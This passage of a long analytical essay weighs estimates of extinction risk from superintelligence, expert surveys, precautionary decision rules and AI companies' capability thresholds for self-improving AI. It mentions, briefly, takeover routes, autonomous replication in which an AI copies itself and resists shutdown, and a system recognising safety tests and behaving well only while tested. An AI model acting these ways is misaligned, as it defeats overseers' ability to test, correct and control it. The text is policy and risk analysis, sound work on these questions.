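The more steps the routes have in common, the less the extra routes add.

| Steps that all twenty routes share | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |
| All 5 | 3% |

People can agree on the probability of every step and still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of 15, because they disagree about independence. Sceptics can point out that most proposed takeovers depend on several of the abilities on RAND's list, so a good defence against any one of them would block nearly every route. Defenders of the argument reply that a machine that fails by one route can try another. That works only if the first failure doesn't expose the machine, and people would be unlikely to overlook an attempted pandemic.

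Steps within a route can also depend on each other, which has the opposite effect. Perhaps nobody knows whether a superintelligence would find such steps easy or hard. If the two cases are equally likely, and each step has an 80% chance of success in the easy case and a 20% chance in the hard one, the average is still 50%. But the chance of completing a single five-step route rises from 3% to (0.8^5 + 0.2^5)/2, or 16%. With twenty routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, because at least one almost certainly succeeds in the easy case and almost certainly none does in the hard case. The number of routes then matters much less than which case is real. Which case is real depends on how far the machine's abilities exceed those of its opponents, and writing more scenarios can't determine that.

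### When the calculation is wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the probability is very low. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that readers need is

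P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Take an analyst who calculates that a new AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. You think there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00009 + 0.005 ≈ 0.5%

This is about 50 times her figure, and 98% of it comes from the second term. Her model, however careful, barely affects the result, which depends mainly on the 5%, a guess with no model behind it. A guess of 1% would have given 0.1%, and a guess of 20% would have given 2%. Like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line, the guess stands for whatever the analyst didn't consider.

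A 10% chance of faulty reasoning is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, and that a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation, in the model of the particular case, and in the theory behind it. The designers of Castle Bravo were wrong about the lithium, and rechecking their arithmetic would not have helped. For superintelligence, the theory is the weakest part because nobody has a well-tested one.

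Ord and colleagues were writing about the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black hole disaster. The danger is negligible if the physics is right, but nobody can be nearly that sure that it is, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the physics is wrong.

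A second argument can reduce this remaining risk if it doesn't rely on the same assumptions as the first. In the AI example, if another analyst independently reached the same conclusion, and her reasoning also had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both arguments were wrong would be 1%. The estimate would fall from 0.5% to about 0.06%.

Ord and colleagues agree that uncertainty about an argument can also mean that the danger is smaller than calculated. When the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any mistake means the true risk is higher, and when it is close to 100%, a mistake means it is lower. The formula therefore weakens near-certainty of doom as well as near-certainty of safety. If an argument puts the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall probability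 falls to 81%. Estimates around 10% change much less.

### What forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at nearly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

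The institute then brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its mind much. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them closer, but expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

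AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of the responses. It asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

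The answers varied widely around the median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, with some as high as 100%. He takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on.

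The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI disasters of different sizes. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. IDM also describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds.

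| Survey | Event | By when | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | No date | 10% |
| MIT study, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI leads to the deaths of over 10% of all people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
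| Institute's panel, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The 10% figure appears in three rows and means something different in each. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive. People could also lose power permanently without anyone dying.

Wording can change forecasts even when the events described are nearly the same. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2098, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, it could easily move a probability from 2% to 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey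 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered the objection that the framing of an earlier round had shaped the answers.

Researchers at University College London got a very different result when they asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes that the survey suggests AI researchers are not. Both surveys could be accurate, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation, which she considers certain.

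The institute's panel comes closest to testing P1, because it collected separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed adds to the danger by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Because the scenarios differ in AI's abilities as well as its rate of progress, the fivefold difference doesn't show how much of the danger comes from speed.

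In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. He warns that their answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. Treating the answers as further evidence would partly mean counting the same researchers twice. Human experts also read polls and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their opinions independently, though nobody knows how much weaker.

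### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

Much of the public debate in autumn 2026 was about a single X post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After Coxon resigned from the company, Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was "\>10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was not Anthropic's estimate, and that Hubinger later said the risk from current models was low. He was thinking of future superintelligence, which he said researchers have no plan to align.

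Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction covered the period to 2036, but others shortened it almost immediately. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the date as 2030. If the risk were the same each year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over four.

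Hinton called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable in a BBC interview, where he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two statements are compatible if 10% only measures his confidence, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. But a viewer who heard only the number could easily mistake it for the result of a calculation.

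Other researchers gave higher estimates. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

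*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time limit in the statement it cites. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition makes his figure hard to compare with the others. For example, a forecaster might think the risk is 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and consider regulation 80% likely. Her overall estimate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6%. If politicians took that figure as a reason not to regulate, the risk by her estimate would rise to 20%.

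Some warnings gave no probability of catastrophe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. After METR's report on Anthropic, the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's reply complaining that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something much milder. A precise percentage from Lifland wouldn't have helped unless he also said which of these he meant.

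### Whether the numbers are usable

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened (as insurers do for fires), on a well-tested theory (as astronomers do for asteroid impacts), or on judgement alone. Nothing like human extinction by AI has happened before and nobody has a theory of it, so the published figures come from judgement, and giving them as percentages makes them look more exact than they are. Shendruk similarly says that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

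Judgement can be reliable if a forecaster has a good record on the same kind of question, but nobody can build up such a record on extinction. If 100 planets like Earth were each about to create a superintelligence, the experts' estimate of 3% would imply about a 95% chance of extinction on at least one of them, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply about a 32% chance. We could learn a lot about which group was right from the results on 100 planets, but we can learn almost nothing from one, because survival is 97% likely on one estimate and 99.6% likely on the other.

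Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious arguments. That is a fair demand of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. It fits a probability less well, since one dry day doesn't show that a forecast of likely rain was wrong. We can test a forecaster only against a record of many forecasts, so her objection comes back to the lack of such a record.

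People who reject the numbers can still commit the "safe uncertainty fallacy" that Alexander accused Cowen of, which is to infer safety from ignorance. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to support 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake, because they say only that governments shouldn't base policy on the numbers. But an official who sees no figure may well act as if the risk were zero, which is an estimate with no better support. The opposite mistake is to assign an outcome a 50% chance because one knows nothing about it. Doing that for extinction, a golden age and little change would give a total of 150%, though the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

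*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probabilities with the case of *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested figures whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It treats the difference between the shuttle and AI as only one of degree. The difference seems larger than that, because the engineers could say which part would fail, that cold weather made this more likely, and what would happen next. Their managers could have checked the reasoning behind this harm pathway even without an agreed probability.

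Kaplan and Garrick would partly agree with *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Some people refuse to use probability when they lack data, and Kaplan and Garrick replied that in that case there is nothing else one can use. This justifies stating a probability but doesn't make it precise. They thought a single number was too little to describe a risk, and recommended a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% conveys some of that uncertainty, which a bare "10%" omits.

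The probability estimates are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend, because if a government multiplied the lives at stake by the probability of losing them, moving from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would justify over 160 times as much spending. Some decision rules don't need probabilities at all. The estimates work better for finding out where people disagree, which is why Carlsmith published his. Two people who say 1% and 30% may discover that they agree about everything except premise 5.

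Forecasts of smaller disasters can partly test the forecasters. The institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such a disaster, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these medians imply a roughly 15% chance of such a disaster by 2031. With enough short-term questions like this, the institute could find out which forecasters are good at judging harm from AI. But the two camps in its earlier study mostly disagreed about things that no question answered before 2030 would settle, and forecasters who predict accidents well may be no better than anyone else at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

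## Deciding what to do about a danger that cannot be described

Companies and governments have to decide whether to continue with self-improving AI even though forecasters can't agree on how dangerous it is. Decisions are easiest under ordinary risk, where people know what might happen and how likely it is. A roulette player can't tell where the ball will land but knows it is equally likely to land in any of the wheel's 37 pockets.

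People face deep uncertainty when they cannot state or agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Suppose you find an unfamiliar mushroom in the woods. It may be delicious, or it may destroy your liver. You can't work out the odds because you have no record of people eating it, and it may do something you haven't thought of.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, from ignorance, where they don't even know all the outcomes. Superintelligence involves both. Extinction is a widely recognized possible outcome with no reliable probability, and there may be others that no one has identified.

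### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a company can either let an AI system keep improving itself or delay. Delay is worth 0, a superintelligence that turns out well +100, and a catastrophe −1,000. These figures are invented, and for now they rest on the assumption that delay has no downside and removes the danger.

To maximise expected value, the company multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the higher total. If p is the probability of catastrophe, continuing is worth

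100(1 − p) − 1,000p

which is positive when p is below about 9%. At 3%, continuing is worth +67, and at 10% it is worth −10. Informed people give estimates on both sides of that line, so two people can both follow this rule and recommend opposite policies.

People who follow maximin choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would delay, because 0 is better than −1,000, and they wouldn't need a probability to decide. As a general rule, this is too timid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the 5 has only a 1% chance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case anyway. One is that people should assume unfavourable probabilities when nobody can state precise ones. The other is that bad outcomes deserve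 extra weight, which could still be true if forecasters agreed on the odds.

The remaining rule is to keep options open when a step can't be undone. If you leave the mushroom uneaten, you can come back tomorrow with an expert. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8%, so continuing is worth +12. A year's delay subtracts 5 but gives researchers time to test the system and scrap it if it is dangerous. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 0.92 × 100 − 5, or +87. If the test misses half of the dangerous systems, waiting is still worth +47. If it misses all of them, waiting is worth only +7, and the company would do better to go ahead. So irreversibility is a reason to delay only if people learn something in the meantime, and if no one can describe a harm pathway, they may not know what to test for.

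### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin can serve as a precautionary principle, a rule for acting against possible harm before scientists are certain of it. He limited it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
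- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Superintelligence plainly involves unreliable probabilities and an unacceptable outcome. It is less clear that people care little about the gains. A healthy 30-year-old might willingly give up a cure for ageing to avoid a chance of extinction, but someone with a terminal illness might be giving up the only thing that could save them.

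Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Hardly anyone opposes a precaution that requires giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Real disputes are usually about precautions that require large sacrifices, and delaying superintelligence could require very large ones and still fail.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic stops people from demanding precautions against anything they can imagine, but a danger without a harm pathway may not meet that requirement. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. Nobody can derive such a mechanism from P1 to P4 alone. The best argument for insisting on a mechanism is that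 people otherwise can't tell dangers from fantasies. Someone could claim that a new telescope will provoke hostile aliens in some unknowable way, and a critic would have no causal step to check. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, add that, in practice, people can hardly know which precaution will work best if they don't understand the causes.

The best argument for acting without a known mechanism is that some of the worst surprises came from effects nobody had listed. Boyer-Kassem reports Stirling and Gee's view that precaution matters most when people can't define the outcomes. One of their examples is the damage chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer. Manufacturers had sold CFCs for decades before chemists worked out in 1974 how they could destroy ozone, and a regulator who insisted on a mechanism would not have acted before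 then.

But the example wouldn't have helped anyone identify CFCs as dangerous in advance. In the 1930s they seemed unusually safe, and a rule against every chemical with possible unknown effects would also have banned the poisonous refrigerants they replaced, along with nearly every other chemical.

A threat can be realistic without a known mechanism if people have other evidence for it. Late medieval ports isolated travellers during plague outbreaks, centuries before anyone knew about bacteria, because plague had often arrived by ship. Superintelligence has no such record, so the claim that it would be powerful and unpredictable doesn't seem to meet Gardiner's requirement alone. Instrumental convergence provides a motive, the break-ins of July 2026 provide a precedent for some early steps, and the partly worked-out routes to takeover provide several channels of harm. Together these seem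 enough to make the threat a realistic possibility, but they also make it a danger that people can describe.

### When the precaution might cause the catastrophe

Turner and Hartzell build on a 2002 paper by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a state of knowledge about its causes, and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the mere possibility of it is enough to require the remedy. Manson objected that the remedy might also lead to catastrophe, so the principle both requires and forbids the remedy.

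He was adapting a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. His critics answer that there might be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds.

Under the catastrophe principle, governments must delay superintelligence because it might kill everyone. The principle also requires them not to delay it, because a plague that only a superintelligence could stop might kill everyone first, or a less careful developer might take the lead.

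An obvious fix is to require some minimum of evidence. Steel replies that the possible harms of a precaution can meet that minimum too. He therefore adds a consistency test, which says that nobody may justify a precaution with a version of the principle that also counts against it. Under this test, the unstoppable plague is easy to dismiss unless someone has evidence for it. The careless developer is harder to dismiss, because anyone who considers superintelligence a realistic threat must think the same of a carelessly built one. If one company's delay would probably give a careless rival the lead, the delay fails Steel's test, though a delay that binds all the leading developers might pass.

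Suppose a careful company's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a year's delay would cut this to 8%. A careless rival's system has a 20% chance. If q is the chance that the delay lets the rival get there first, the total risk with the delay is

0.08(1 − q) + 0.2q

which is more than 10% once q is above one in six.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares several kinds of pause. The leading developer could spend some of its lead on safety work. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government could impose a longer moratorium, though an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. An international ban would leave careless developers fewer places to go, but strict enforcement might lead towards totalitarian government, and the ban might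 never end. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could help cause an explosive advance in AI afterwards, if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime.

In 2006, Martin Peterson made a more formal objection than Manson's. He proved that even a weak precautionary rule conflicts with some apparently reasonable conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem replies that the proof requires a complete list of outcomes, which people often lack in the cases where precaution matters most. The proof also assumes that some reduction in the chance of disaster can exactly offset any loss of ordinary benefits, which someone who considers disasters incomparably worse will deny. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends Peterson's results to both kinds of case, so his objection can't be dismissed on those grounds alone.

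### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison is imperfect because a developer, unlike a patient, would be choosing for everyone.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when

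(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. Taken literally, this means accepting a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which few people would do. Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less as life gets longer, but at the rate he takes from health economics the limit falls only to about 93%. The assumed lifespan matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

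He then asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the present risk of catastrophe, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If t comes out at zero or less, people should build it at once. At a risk of 10%, waiting pays only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year, because a person who waits has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year anyway.

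This counts only people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would ignore ordinary deaths and compare the danger from AI with other threats of extinction. Suppose those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until a superintelligence arrives to prevent them, and the risk from AI starts at 10%.

| Yearly cut in AI's risk | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for humanity's survival |
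|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 50% | 19 months | 6 years |
| 90% | 12 months | 28 months |

Two people can have identical beliefs about AI, yet one should build superintelligence now and the other should wait 22 years. Bostrom says in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set the second perspective aside for later work. In what appears to be his reply to a reader on LessWrong, he adds that he wouldn't argue that the first perspective is correct.

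Binder had already compared AI's risk with humanity's other dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore persuade developers to deploy AGI sooner, which could cancel out some of the techniques' benefit.

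In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% suggests. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system.

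In one of his models, they test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to the danger. If the danger stayed at 80%, the system would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time. At 20% it would do so about half the time, and at 10% about 73% of the time. Such tests catch the worst systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. These figures hold only if the system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

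A late pause is hardest to arrange in an intelligence explosion, because the company would have to stop when progress was fastest and a lead of a few months might matter most. If Noah Smith is right that slowing down only postpones the explosion, an early pause does little good unless researchers use it to make the later system safer.

Bostrom's case for speed also depends on superintelligence being the quickest way to stop people dying. He accepts that if weaker AI or ordinary medicine produced an effective treatment for ageing, it could be sensible to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

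### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill 10^20 people. You think there is one chance in 10^15 that he is telling the truth. The expected loss from refusing is 100,000 lives, so you should pay. If you hesitate, he can name a bigger number. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. People who fear superintelligence also name an enormous loss and ask for sacrifices to avoid it, so critics can accuse them of the same trick.

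Some precautionary rules have a similar weakness. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that without some limit, even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. It then sets out to prove that two ways of adding a limit each violate a condition a good rule should satisfy.

The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. Even the 0.12% that sceptical forecasters gave is about one in 800, and people fasten their seat belts against a risk of well under one in a million per journey. The stakes needn't be astronomical either, since a 0.12% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born.

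But about as many people die every eight weeks. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a sceptic who counts lives this way should accept no more than eight weeks' delay, even to remove the danger completely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept a delay of about 13 years.

The reply depends on the quality of the estimates, and a critic may say that they have no more data behind them than the mugger's threat. That criticism is too harsh for an estimate like Carlsmith's, which rests on stated premises, but not for a bare percentage. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* defends precaution with an argument like Pascal's, but it concerns models that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, and a critic who doubts those predictions can at least inspect the models.

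### Precautions with and without a known route

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and repairing it afterwards, which would be impossible after extinction. Abstaining requires the least knowledge, because it works even if nobody ever learns what would have gone wrong. The other kinds usually require some knowledge of how the harm would come about.

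| Precaution | What people need to know about the route |
|---|---|
| Slow down or pause self-improvement | Almost nothing, if rivals pause too |
| Let outside auditors watch the research | Almost nothing, though they need some idea of what looks wrong |
| Practise shutting systems down | That the danger comes from systems people can still reach |
| Run AI research on isolated networks | That the system would have to get out |
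| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | That the weapon would be biological and someone would order the parts |
| Monitor factories for powerful greenhouse gases | That the attack would be on the climate |
| Give everyone a share of the income from AI | That people would lose power by losing their economic role |

Even the broad measures don't cover every danger. Keeping a machine on an isolated network would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any machine to escape. A pause gives people time to prepare for almost any danger, but it helps little if they don't use that time.

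*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and looks instead to the varied practices of navigation. A captain in fog slows down and posts a lookout without knowing whether the danger is a rock or another ship. But if she knows there is a rock, she can steer round it, which disrupts the voyage much less than stopping. So even people who already favour a pause have reason to look for specific ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm.

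Governments don't have to be sure how AI would cause harm before they spend money on protection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main aim. Faster vaccine production would help against AI only if the danger were biological, but it would save lives in any ordinary pandemic.

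## How companies and governments set thresholds for self-improving AI

A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability at which a developer or law requires added safeguards. The leading AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety rules. The thresholds for weapons describe who might misuse a model, what that person would do with it and who would suffer, but those for self-improving AI mostly describe how fast research would go or how much of it the AI would do. The companies' rules therefore lack much the same mechanism as the argument from P1 to P4.

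### A weapon and a speed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for weapons if it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, which OpenAI expects would make terrorist attacks more likely. OpenAI's testers know the steps such a novice would have to take, so they check whether a model gives useful information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. They also check whether it can order the materials online.

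A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such help could be entirely harmless. OpenAI is cautious at this level because self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, so its safety work has to be well advanced before a model reaches Critical.

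OpenAI's Critical threshold means that AI can do all of AI research. OpenAI would conclude this from either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. For example, a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | AI self-improvement |
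|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice (High); an expert, or the model itself (Critical) | Researchers using the model, or the model itself |
| Act | Making a known weapon (High) or a new one (Critical) | AI research |
| Harm | Terrorist attacks, with possibly millions of deaths | New risks that current oversight might miss |
| Response at High | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release | Security controls |
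| Response at Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |

OpenAI puts an ability on its main list only if someone can identify a "causal pathway for a severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet it justifies including self-improvement by saying that a rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The pathway it describes leads from faster research to failing oversight, without reaching a severe harm. OpenAI could complete the pathway using its other thresholds, since much faster research might produce a model that can design new weapons before anyone has prepared safeguards. Self-improvement would then be a warning sign of dangers the company has already described. But OpenAI also worries about new risks that its staff might fail to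 identify, and it has no pathway for those.

OpenAI keeps autonomous replication on a secondary list because it considers the threat model too immature. Yet this ability of an AI to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources is a step in several proposed takeover routes, including Karnofsky's. OpenAI therefore gives a higher status to self-improvement, even though people have described fewer of the steps by which it would lead to harm.

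Anthropic's thresholds for weapons are similar to OpenAI's. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says a model reaches CB-1 if it could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity makes novel weapons hard to develop. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel weapons to fit its threat model better. Because they had that threat model, its staff could notice that the threshold was measuring the wrong thing. A month earlier the company had also revised its threshold for AI research, but only to explain which quantity has to double.

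### Loss of control as the stated harm

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, in September 2023. Version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. A model crosses the policy's threshold for AI research if it can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 the company explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, which is usually harder. In the growth model, progress depends on E^λ, where E is research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort.

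In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". The company says such self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 update of its Frontier Safety Framework covered models that could speed up AI research to a destabilizing degree. The company was concerned that people might misuse such a model, or that the model might act on its own inside the process that builds its successors, so it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of these models, which could do damage even if they were never released. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

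OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in September 2026, when it called for international standards. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It warned that if AI did more of the research than people could follow, people might lose practical control over how AI develops, and AI could then become "more dangerous, less aligned, and, on the whole, a danger to people". The quoted passage restates the danger without explaining how the harm would happen.

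On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that even if a system were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This argument is very close to the step from P3 to P4, and the passenger on his way to the airport is a counterexample to it too.

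Altman and Brockman value human control for its own sake, and would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. On that view, losing control is itself the harm, so nobody has to explain how it would lead to deaths. The position is coherent, and many people would agree with it, but it supports a smaller claim than the one about extinction. Someone who would happily live under a wise and kind machine has no reason to accept it.

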